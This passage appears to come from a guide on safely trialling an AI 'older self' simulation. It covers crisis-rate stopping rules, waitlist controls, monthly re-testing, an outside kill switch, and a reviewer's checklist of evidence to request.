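Some users will have a crisis for reasons unrelated to the simulation. Suppose 1% of similar people have one in any three months. The operator should then expect about 20 cases among 2,000 users over that period, and 30 or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The operator should stop new sign-ups if there are 30 cases, and should immediately investigate even a single case that seems linked to the older self.

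If more people apply than the service can admit, the operator can choose at random who starts now and who waits a month. Those waiting provide a control group at little cost. They should have access to the same crisis information as everyone else.

Monitoring should also cover the software, so the operator should repeat the scripts every month and whenever a supplier changes the model. Users need a way to report harm without talking to the older self, and someone outside the product team needs the authority to switch the simulation off.

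### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should see the evidence for each answer, and a missing answer counts as a no.

| Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Has the team shown why a letter or form isn't enough? | A comparison on the outcome that matters to users |
| Does screening come before any upload? | The questions, cut-offs and referral messages |
| Does the character drop its role in a crisis? | Transcripts of direct and indirect disclosures |
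| Can users tell which parts are invented? | Their answers straight afterwards and a week later |
| Are expectations close to real rates? | Estimates before and after, with the source of each rate |
| Do users see more than one option, with comparable difficulties? | Stories generated with the options swapped |
| Can sponsors influence the story or see users' answers? | The contract and the full prompt |
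| Can users leave easily, and does the programme end? | Farewell tests and the session limit |
| Did the team choose its model for safety before persuasiveness? | The scoring rules and the rejected models |
| Did people check the automated scores? | Agreement between human and model scorers |
| Did follow-up last at least three months? | Results for each group, including dropouts |
| What rate of serious harm can't the trial rule out? | The calculation, with the number of users |
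| Did the team set its stopping rules in advance? | A dated plan |
| Who can switch the system off tonight? | A name and a phone number |
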